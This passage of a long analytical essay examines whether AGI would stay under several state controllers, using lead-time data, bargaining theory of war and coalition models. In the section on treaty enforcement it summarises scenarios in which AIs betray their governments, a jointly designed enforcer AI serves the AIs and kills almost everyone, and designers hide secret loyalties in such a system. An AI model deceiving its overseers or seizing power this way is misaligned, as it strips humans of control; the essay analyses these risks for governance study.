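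Several controllers might remain partly because the country that leads in AI may not lead in manufacturing. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that no single AI threshold confers a decisive advantage, and that the economic gains go to whoever spreads the technology fastest through industry. It reports that China accounted for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. An American AGI could design better machines sooner, but China might build more of them once it had a similar AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly notes that leading in frontier models will not necessarily make the United States and China the largest economic beneficiaries.

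Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason, because they could protect a state that had fallen far behind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon expects countermeasures to keep nuclear forces safe from AGI. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy or block nearly all of the defender's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

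If Fearon is right, no state could become a hegemon by conquering the other nuclear powers. But a country can be safe from invasion and still lose its AGI programme to sabotage, and its government would probably not start a nuclear war over a series of ruined training runs. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Fearon's argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect about nine states to stay independent than to expect them to keep their ability to build AGI. Karl Mueller, another contributor, also worries that a government could still attack because it mistakenly fears being disarmed.

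### How long leads have lasted

Whether rivals would catch up in time depends partly on how far behind they start. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median model has led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

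These figures describe competition between models, and every leader The Decoder names is American. If the US government took control of the leading American labs, as several writers expect, frequent changes in which lab leads would not produce a second controller. Those changes show that companies can quickly match one another when they hire from the same pool of researchers and buy the same chips. Catching up is harder for a Chinese company. The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China at two to three months, about half of MIRI's 2025 estimate.

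Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. This gap matters for proliferation because an open-weight AGI could give a controller's power to anyone with enough hardware to run it. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months, and in May 2026 it put it at four months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Epoch AI's latest figures, in *Open-weight models*, are for narrower abilities and show longer lags.

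| What Epoch measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, earlier estimate | 3 months (about 7 index points) |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (8 index points) |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The true lag in general ability may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, or nearly eight months. The comparison may overstate the gap if testers run open models through outside hosting companies whose service lowers the models' scores.

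Even eight months is short next to the four years of the American nuclear monopoly. But the lag is short because companies keep publishing their models' weights, and they or their governments could end this once the models became dangerous enough. Followers also learn from the outputs of the leader's models, and would lose this help if the leader kept its best model to itself. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*, Anthropic believes that stricter export rules, a crackdown on chip smuggling and faster adoption of AI at home could give the democracies a lead of one to two years over China. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and has a commercial interest in such rules.

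### Why a short lead might still be decisive

Under recursive self-improvement, a lead could grow much larger in ability while staying just as short in months. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's current level *L* months later. If the leader's research speeds up to *s* times today's pace and stays there for at least *L* months, the leader will be ahead by *s* × *L* months of progress at today's pace.

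| Speed of research | Gap in ability with a 4-month lead | Gap in ability with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 times faster | 1.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times faster | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30 times faster | 10 years | 17.5 years |

If research ran at ten times today's pace, a follower seven months behind would face a rival that was ahead by nearly six years' worth of today's progress. The follower would reach that level seven months later, but by then the leader could have sabotaged its data centres. This assumes that the follower's research eventually speeds up just as much. Its delay will grow if it has too few chips for that, but it will catch up if research runs into a limit. We cannot tell which will happen from a record of seven-week leads at today's pace.

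Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when a lead fades and when it feeds on itself. The model follows a leader's advantage over one follower in technology, in the use of AI across the economy, and in hardware. Its equation for the technology gap is

*dx*/*dt* = *φ* + *λx* + *βz*

Here *x* is the leader's advantage in technology and *z* is its advantage in deployment, both on a logarithmic scale. The head start *φ* fades after a few months or years, and *β* measures how much the leader learns from using its AI. A negative *λ* means that the lead shrinks as rivals copy the technology. At −0.25, for example, a lead that nothing else affects halves in just under three years. A positive *λ* means that better AI speeds up the next improvement, as in an intelligence explosion. At +0.1, the lead doubles in about seven years.

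A lead can also grow when *λ* is negative, because better technology increases deployment and deployment improves the technology. Let *ρ* be the effect of technology on deployment, and let *λ*₂ be the rate at which a lead in deployment decays. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when *βρ* is greater than *λλ*₂. In the scenario Sytsma calls a scaling wall, *βρ* is 0.005 and *λλ*₂ is 0.0625, so the lead shrinks. In the development flywheel scenario, *βρ* is 0.81 and *λλ*₂ is 0.04, so the lead grows without any intelligence explosion.

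Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 21% of runs. In another 28% it grew slowly, leaving the leader on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times richer, and 96% of those runs included self-reinforcing technology. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common, but the lead still faded in 20% to 24% of runs whether the head start lasted three months or two years.

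These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, and nobody knows the true values, so they are not probabilities. The model also assumes that AGI can replace any human worker and works reliably, and it leaves out war. In the model, whether a lead fades depends less on the length of the head start than on how quickly rivals copy and how strongly success leads to further success. Followers in the model can also do much more about a gap while it is small, and an intelligence explosion is hard to counter once established. States that wanted to balance against a leader would therefore have to act early, when they had the least evidence that they needed to.

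### What excluded states could do

Countries far behind in AI could try to stop the leaders instead of catching up. One proposal is for middle powers, which have influence but cannot match the United States or China, to form a coalition to deter both from building superintelligence. Members would impose economic penalties on a superpower that continued, and would recognise a right to self-defence against its programme. Supporters hope these penalties would slow the superpowers long enough for the coalition to organise a credible military threat.

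Critics of the plan reply that a government expecting superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The United States could also press the coalition's members one at a time, as Qin did with its rivals, offering each a reason to defect early. China has its own ways of pressing them. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for members that leave. They also think a government would be hard to tempt if it expected an American superintelligence to end its country's independence even in the best case.

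The force of this objection depends on how many members the coalition can lose and still function. Suppose it has ten, each with a 90% chance of resisting pressure, independently of the others. The chance that all ten resist is only 35%, but the chance that at least seven do is 99%, so a coalition that could function with any seven members would be fairly safe. However, the members are not interchangeable. Only the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, so Washington would concentrate its pressure on the Dutch, and one defection might persuade other members that the coalition would fail.

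If the coalition succeeded, nobody would have superintelligence, so there would be neither one controller nor several. The coalition would also have to keep policing both superpowers for as long as superintelligence remained possible to build.

A plan for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would allow development to continue. It builds on the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance. An international organisation would gather the bulk of the world's most advanced computing power into a few secure facilities and develop AI there. The organisation and every participating country could monitor and halt the work, by methods ranging from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by one country alone. Britain, France and the European Union could begin by founding a coalition open to everyone and announcing, in somewhat ambiguous terms, what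 they would act to stop.

This plan leaves much of the case for convergence intact, since it has one main AGI project and shares out only the power to stop it. A weak state has good reason to prefer a share of that power to a strong state's promise. But an off-switch in a shared data centre would not stop a member that has secretly copied the model weights and has enough chips elsewhere to run them. Members could also threaten to halt the project to get their way on unrelated matters. The plan's author argues that states with equally good AI would still compete, because whichever automated its factories fastest could pull ahead and then turn them to military production. This is a problem for any arrangement meant to keep several controllers equal.

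### RAND's eight futures

The number of developers does not by itself determine who benefits from AGI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and whom it empowers.

| | Empowers the United States | Empowers its adversaries | Weakens both | AGI development halts |
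|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race closely** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues argue that expensive computing and tight export controls favour centralisation, while a breakthrough that made training much cheaper would favour many developers. Model weights are easy to copy, so the number of controllers also depends on whether the weights' owners share them.

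The scenario in which a coalition of democracies leads comes closest to a stable world with several controllers. Developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, and its defensive military uses keep pace with its offensive ones. The allies widen their lead by denying chips to their adversaries, but nobody eliminates anybody else. If attack had the advantage, as Tyre expects, the same starting point could lead to a very different outcome.

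The study also considers an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on the rest of the world, but includes it in the first two columns because such gains tend to favour one side. Joint control by the United States and China therefore has no separate place in the table. Pavel and colleagues tested their scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. They chose the scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the equal number in each row doesn't indicate which row is more probable.

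### What would count against several controllers

The clearest evidence against this view would be a leader whose advantage in ability kept growing as AI took over its research. Measuring the lead in months could be misleading, because the lag might stay constant while the gap in ability multiplied. Epoch's index shows a gap of 8 points, compared with 7 in an earlier estimate, but that difference is too small to prove anything. If the gap grew to several times that size and the same developer stayed in front throughout, it would be hard to keep expecting rivals to catch up. Sytsma recommends also watching how fast AI spreads through the economy, how much the leader invests in hardware, and how much its models improve through use.

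Waltz's argument would look much weaker if countries able to build their own AGI gave up trying in return for access to someone else's, without demanding a veto or a copy of the weights. Fearon's would too if a state learned to track its rivals' missile submarines reliably, since those submarines are among the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy in a first strike.

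## Whether rivals would merge by agreement or by conquest

Rivals could merge by agreeing to place their AGI under common control, or one could conquer the rest. Both sides lose something in a war, so it is puzzling that rational rivals would ever fight. Political scientists have studied this puzzle for decades, and their answer gives some idea of when a merger is possible.

### Why some deal should beat a war

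Fearon (1995) gives the central result in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Suppose two states dispute $100. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *c*_A and *c*_B, as fractions of the prize. Both prefer a peaceful division to war whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. The width of this range equals the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon assumes that the states can divide the prize as finely as they like and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

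Two controllers of AGI could avoid the losses of a war by sharing what they would otherwise fight over, roughly in proportion to their chances of winning. They could do this by merging, or by keeping separate AGIs and dividing territory, trade or influence. Merging has an advantage over keeping separate AGIs only if common control would make them keep a deal they would otherwise break.

### Why rivals fight anyway

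Rivals may misjudge each other because each has private information about its own strength and a motive to bluff. If both sides in the $100 example felt sure of winning, each would value war at $80 and no split would satisfy both. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

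To prove that its AGI could disable a rival's defences, a government might have to reveal the weakness it meant to exploit, and the rival would then repair it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states misread each other's progress. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he expects racing companies and countries to neglect safety. A faster race may settle sooner which side is stronger, but it also gives the weaker side less time to secure a deal while it still has something to bargain with.

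The final say over a single world authority seems hard to divide. Fearon doubts that such prizes explain many wars, since states can compensate one another with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a prize being hard to divide never explains a war by itself. War is a destructive gamble, so both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds. The United States and China could, in principle, award control of AGI this way. They won't, because the loser would still have its army and its own AGI, and nobody could make it accept the result.

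That is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it. Fearon compares one version to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack if striking first, instead of second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than *c*_A + *c*_B. If Herd is right that the first controller to attack probably wins, AGI could meet this condition. Fearon considers such extreme cases rare. European leaders in 1914 exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

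Another version arises when a concession strengthens the side that receives it. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and war followed. Fearon adds that small, gradual transfers can avoid this problem, because no single one changes the military odds very much. Two countries could pool their chips this way, a few thousand at a time, but not a finished model, because a rival that has copied the weights has the whole model and can keep it.

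Powell traces all these commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. The clearest case is a state that expects to become much weaker. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have expected it to keep that promise once it was stronger. A declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. Better information does not solve this problem. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

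### A worked example

Suppose two controllers dispute a prize worth 1 a year for ten years. One side is declining and would win a war today with probability 0.4. The war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9 to the declining side and 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 = 5.9 to its rival.

From next year, the rival's AGI will let it dictate terms. The most the rival can hand over this year is the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. It can promise more later, but once it is dominant it will have no reason to keep that promise. The declining side therefore fights, because fighting is worth 3.9 to it.

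A merger that split the prize 60/40 would give the rival 6.0 and the declining side 4.0. They could secure only 5.9 and 3.9 by fighting, so both want the merger if it binds. Without a binding agreement, Powell's general condition also implies war. War follows when the shift in power during one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the value of the prize minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Here the surplus is only 10 − 5.9 − 3.9 = 0.2, while the rival's value of war rises by 3.0 within a year, from 5.9 to 8.9.

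Peace can last even if the declining side loses some of its strength. In the next table, its chance of winning changes once, after the first year. From then on, its rival offers it just enough to make war unattractive.

| Declining side's chance of winning next year | Most it can get by waiting | Value of fighting now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.5 | 3.9 | Wait |
| 35% | 4.05 | 3.9 | Wait |
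| 30% | 3.6 | 3.9 | Fight |
| 20% | 2.7 | 3.9 | Fight |
| 0% | 1.0 | 3.9 | Fight |

A sudden drop in one side's chance of winning a war to below one in three leads to war, but a slow decline may not. If the chance fell from 40% to zero in equal steps over seven years, the rival could keep the peace throughout by handing over about nine tenths of the prize in the first year and less each year after that. The declining side would end up just as powerless as after a sudden drop to zero, but fighting would never leave it better off than waiting.

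Recursive self-improvement is dangerous for bargaining because it could shorten the seven years to one. Nuclear weapons could help whether or not Fearon is right that AGI will not let anyone disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, the declining side's position never collapses, so it has less need of a merger. If he is wrong, the cost of a nuclear war may still deter it from fighting. If that cost is 3 or more, fighting would be worth no more to it than taking 1 and submitting. The rival would then become dominant peacefully, without a merger or a conquest.

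Fearon's theory does not predict when a particular war will break out. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the theory's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads.

### Whether AGI could make a merger binding

Rivals that agreed to merge would need a way to enforce their treaty, since no court can make a superpower comply. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses unification by treaty among several powers with advanced AI. The parties would gain a great deal by ending their arms race, and AI might make the agreement much easier to monitor and enforce. Bostrom does not assume that they would succeed, since they could still fail to agree on terms.

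*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes such an enforcer. The American and Chinese AIs design a new AI called Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. No later order or retraining can change that purpose. Both countries then gradually replace their AI chips with tamper-evident ones that run only Consensus-1. Because the replacement is gradual, neither side suddenly becomes weaker than the other, which matters for the reason Powell gives.

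Consensus-1 would solve the commitment problem in the worked example if both sides could trust it. But it would have to refuse orders from both governments, so it could not be an obedient AGI, and people could not correct its mistakes as they could an obedient system's. Two governments could each have a perfectly obedient AGI and still not know how to build a machine that would faithfully carry out a treaty even if they later changed their minds.

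Each side would also have to trust the other not to hide a secret loyalty in the enforcer's design. In the worked example, suppose the declining side expects to get nothing if its rival has hidden one. Fighting gives it 3.9 and an honest merger gives it 4.0, so it would refuse to merge if it saw more than a 2.5% chance of betrayal. If war reduced each side's payoff by 1 instead of 0.1, it could accept a 25% chance. The declining side would have to use its own AGI to look for hidden loyalties, and that AGI may be less capable than the one its rival used to hide them. Inspection would be most reliable while the two sides were nearly equal, so they would have to build the enforcer before either had a commanding lead.

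In the race ending of the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, neither country's AI is loyal to people, and Consensus-1, the successor they design together, serves the AIs and eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is loyal, but the Chinese one betrays its government, which falls from power a few years later. In another writer's variant, both AIs are loyal, and Consensus-1 takes account of both governments' aims. So the treaty serves a country only if the AI negotiating for it is loyal. An obedient AGI meets that requirement, but its government would still have to verify the rival's contribution.

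The AI Futures Project scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* starts with several closely matched AIs and also ends with Consensus-1. A reader commenting on the project's blog objected to treating Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter and called it an illusion that people would remain in charge. This worry is fair for any enforcer that people cannot overrule. But if people can overrule it, the stronger party may do so, and the treaty would no longer be binding.

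Supporters of a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight propose that states set progressively stronger milestones for cooperation and agree on ways to slow or pause AI development during disputes. This would give states practice at cooperating and some evidence about each other. But a government that intended to break the final agreement would still have reason to keep the early ones, because doing so would require little and give it more time. Supporters also claim that the economic gains from AI are similar whether countries pursue it together or alone. That may be true of the total, but a state that won the race alone would not have to share the gains.

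### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Companies in the same country should find it easier to commit to a merger, because a court can enforce a contract between them. But the best-known promise to merge efforts, the OpenAI Charter of 2018, was not a contract. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

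Under its promise to stop competing with a rival, OpenAI would decide whether that rival shared its values, took safety seriously and had an even chance of success. In a close race, both companies could expect to win, so neither would think it should be the one to stop. The promise also does not specify what the rival would give OpenAI in return, such as a share of control. It addresses the danger of a careless race better than the fear of what a successful rival might do with its AGI.

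OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April by OpenAI's chief executive, set out five principles without repeating the promise. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects before proceeding further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on the company's website in June, although OpenAI (2026) said that month that the five principles guide its work. Altman's principles also oppose concentrating power in a few hands, which is hard to reconcile with merging the leading projects.

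American law may obstruct even modest agreements. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report that those three companies had been talking for several weeks about cooperating on safety, rather than about a broader slowdown. OpenAI said it needed no antitrust waiver for this. A merger of their AGI projects would go much further. Washington could forbid, permit or require such a merger, but nobody has that authority over the American and Chinese governments.

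### How states have united

States have disappeared far more often by force than by agreement. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another. By her count, 66 of the 207 states that existed between 1816 and 2000 died, about 50 of them violently. Most of the violent deaths came before 1945. Fazal credits the later decline largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States supported.

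The three-to-one ratio does not mean that one AGI rival would probably conquer the other. A count of dead states leaves out the many rivals that neither conquered each other nor united. Many of the dead states were weak and lay between stronger ones, whereas the United States and China are both nuclear powers. Some unions also fall between agreement and force. England pushed Scotland into negotiating the union of 1707 by threatening its trade, and Bavaria joined the German Empire by treaty a few years after losing a war to Prussia.

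Joseph Parent's *Uniting States* (2011) describes voluntary union as a rare and extreme form of alliance. Parent expects it only when states share a threat that is serious but not overwhelming, lasts indefinitely, and endangers them about equally. Even then, leaders have to persuade their countries to unite. His examples of unions that lasted are the United States and Switzerland, while the union of Sweden and Norway and the South American state of Gran Colombia broke up.

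William Riker's *Federalism* (1964) similarly describes federation as a bargain. Some politicians want to govern more territory but cannot or will not conquer it, so they offer union instead. Others agree because an outside threat or opportunity makes union worthwhile. Riker found these conditions in every federation he examined. But he chose his cases from federations that had formed, so we cannot learn from them how often threatened neighbours stayed apart. An outside threat may be necessary for union but far from sufficient.

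If Parent and Riker are right, American allies are better candidates for a merger than the United States and China, because those two are each other's main threat. An AI that nobody controlled could give the two superpowers a reason to unite, since it could be equally dangerous to both. If governments are confident that AGI will obey whoever holds it, they lose that reason, and rival governments become more dangerous.

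The Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent for putting a revolutionary weapon under common control. In June 1946, while it had an atomic monopoly, the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and insisted on keeping its veto. A United Nations commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and no treaty followed.

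The theory would predict the disagreement over who should move first. Under the American plan, Stalin would have opened his country to inspectors and given up his bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed without a reliable way to detect a Soviet bomb. Each government could reasonably fear what the other would do before both had carried out their side of the deal. However, some historians doubt that either government seriously wanted the deal, in which case better enforcement would not have saved it. If the United States offered to share AGI today, it would be similarly uncertain whether either side seriously wanted a deal.

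Britain made a desperate offer of union to its ally France in June 1940, as German troops advanced. The British cabinet proposed a Franco-British Union with common citizenship, one war cabinet and joint control of defence, foreign policy and the economy. The offer reached the French government on 16 June. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, supported it, but Marshal Pétain, who favoured an armistice, likened it to fusion with a corpse. Reynaud resigned that evening, and Pétain replaced him.

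France was about to fall to the enemy both countries faced, while Britain still had the Channel and its navy. Some French ministers feared that union would turn France into a British dominion. A government that proposed a merger only when its rival was on the verge of superintelligence would be in a weaker position than France, because it would be proposing to merge with the power it feared.

### What players do in simulated crises

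No two states have yet faced each other with AGI, so some researchers have asked people to play out such crises. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on four years and 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies as their technology advances. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

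Kokotajlo and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, but they wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting over many times until they found the result plausible. They did not base its endings on how often each outcome occurred in the exercises. Consensus-1 is therefore better evidence of what informed people can imagine than of how often rivals would agree to it. Players in the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite often went to war instead.

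Players in these games have both signed agreements and attacked. The games can't be used to estimate how likely either outcome is, because the designers decide how strong an attack is, how well players can verify a promise and how quickly AI improves. According to bargaining theory, the outcome depends on these quantities. Players also risk nothing by starting a war, and they have only a few hours to build trust that governments might build over years. The finding that agreements were fragile is more useful, because it recurred across many groups and matches what Fearon and Powell would expect.

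### Slowing the shift in power instead

In 2026, Kokotajlo's team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation that does not rely on a merger. In the plan, as described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence would arrive only in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly.

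Bargaining theory gives rivals a reason to slow AI development rather than merge, apart from the extra time for safety research. Slower development also slows the shift in power between them, so each year's bargain depends less on promises about a distant future. In the worked example, a collapse in power within one year caused a war, while the same decline over seven years did not. A slowdown also doesn't require either rival to hand over its model weights or obey a jointly built enforcer.

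A slowdown would still require each side to check that the other was complying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspecting whole laboratories, which could enforce detailed limits on research. It argues that China would have a strong incentive to accept reciprocal audits if the United States slowed down first and the alternative was an unstable race. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

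In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments would allow so much inspection, because military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would learn military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Governments would find this easier to accept, but it would do little to stop whoever controls a civilian model from ordering it to plan an attack.

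States would be most tempted to cheat as superintelligence came within reach. A state that believed it could get there before the others could stop it might try, and the others might respond with sabotage or by rejoining the race. Inspectors would have to find such a project early enough to allow a response other than war. If they could, the United States and China would have less reason either to fight or to merge, and both could remain separate controllers of AGI.

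## Whether a controlling coalition would hold together

If a few governments managed to keep AGI from everybody else, their only remaining rivals would be each other, and the outside threat that had united them would be gone.

William Riker expected a coalition to break up once it had defeated all its rivals. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), he argued that players who divide a fixed prize form the smallest coalition they think is sure to win, because every extra member takes a share. Once there are no outsiders left to take from, members can gain only at one another's expense. Riker pointed to the victors of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, who began to quarrel after defeating their common enemy.

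### Why three partners may be safer than two

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin reached a less gloomy result in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a coalition has a known strength, and any group with more than half of the coalition's total strength can expel the rest. The survivors divide the prize in proportion to their strength. But they cannot promise to stop there, so anyone who joins an expulsion has to consider whether they will be expelled next. A coalition is self-enforcing if no group strong enough to expel the others wants to do so.

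In a coalition of three members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two have more than half of the total strength of 12, which is enough to expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining strength and would expel the weaker. The weaker member of any pair therefore refuses to join, and all three stay. If the strongest member's strength grows from 5 to 8, that member has more than half of the new total of 15 and rules alone.

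Riker's principle gives a different answer for parties with strengths 3, 4 and 5. The smallest winning coalition is the two weaker parties, with a combined strength of 7. If they could trust each other afterwards, both would gain by expelling the strongest party. The weakest party's share of the prize would rise from 25% to 43%, and the other's from 33% to 57%. The two theories disagree because Riker's winners can rely on the division they agreed, while parties in the later model can rely only on strength.

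Better enforcement could break a coalition. In a coalition whose members have power 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker members could safely get rid of the strongest if they acquired a machine that bound them to each other, such as a two-party version of Consensus-1. An enforcer protects all three members only if all three control its design.

Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, work through the larger cases in the last two rows of this table.

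| Strengths | Half of the total | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | The 5 alone |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 | All three |
| 3, 4, 8 | 7.5 | The 8 alone |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 11 | The 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | 21 | All five |

In the group of four, the other three members expel the strongest, which has a strength of 10, because it would dominate any trio it belonged to. Those three have a combined strength of 12, and they then hold together. In the group of five, the four weaker members have a combined strength of 22 and could expel the strongest, which has a strength of 20. The second strongest, with a strength of 10, refuses to help because it would be expelled next. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare the strongest member to Stalin and the second strongest to Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, whom the rest of the leadership arrested within months of Stalin's death. A coalition may therefore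 depend on a member whom all the others fear.

In the model, when members are nearly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. A group of four near-equals is unstable because any three of them could expel the fourth and then form a stable group. So adding or losing a single member can set off a purge.

### An unequal pair and a dominant partner

On this theory, joint control by the United States and China would be a poor arrangement, since any unequal pair ends with one ruler. Admitting a third power could be safer. If the two had strengths of 5 and 4, a third member with a strength of more than 1 and less than 9 would make the group self-enforcing, because the strongest member would have less than half the total. A bloc of European and Asian democracies might qualify, but only if it had its own AGI or a reliable way to disable the others'. Adding a member also conflicts with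 Herd's reason for keeping controllers few, which is that each addition is another possible attacker.

The model assumes that expulsion always succeeds and does no harm to the member that carries it out, which is not true of nuclear powers. A member with power 5 whose partner has power 4 already gets 56% of the prize by sharing. It gains from expelling its partner only if it expects to keep more than that after the fight, and a nuclear war would leave it with far less. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites research that describes a similar stalemate in many dictatorships, where the usual state of affairs is a balance among factions that cannot defeat each other. The United States and China could likewise remain partners as long as neither found a way to disarm the other without heavy losses.

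A consortium led by the United States has the same problem as the coalition of 3, 4 and 8, in which one member is stronger than the other two combined. Power here means strength rather than votes, and the United States probably has more than half of the founders' combined military power and advanced chips. Forethought's proposal would put exactly half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. In the model, a member with exactly half the power cannot expel anyone. But the American government could also seize commercial data centres outside the project, and no other founder could stop it by force. The allies would therefore remain members only if Washington wanted them or a safeguard protected them.

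### Uneven growth and hidden growth

A balanced coalition can become unbalanced if one member grows faster than the others. In the 3-4-5 example, the member with strength 5 can rule alone once its strength passes 7, the combined strength of its partners. That 40% rise would take about three and a half years if it gained 10% a year on them, or about six months if its strength doubled every year while theirs stayed the same.

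The partners may see this coming and still fail to act. Once the 5 has grown to 6, the 3 and the 4 could expel it, since together they hold 7 of the total 13. But the 4 would then expel the 3, so the 3 loses whichever side it takes and has no reason to help. The 4 would do better to strengthen the 3 earlier. If it helped the 3 grow to 5, the leader would need more than 9 to rule alone. A middling power in an AGI coalition could therefore protect itself by sharing chips and research with the weakest member.

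All this assumes that everyone knows everyone else's strength. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik studies what happens between dictators and the allies who keep them in power when they don't. He emphasises that no independent authority enforces their agreements and that violence is the final way to settle their disputes. Both conditions also hold between governments that share an AGI. Of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and whose manner of removal Svolik could establish, regime insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32. These figures leave out leaders who died in office or left by the rules, so they don't give the rate at which coalitions fail. But they suggest that the greatest threat to someone who shares power by force comes from the people he shares it with.

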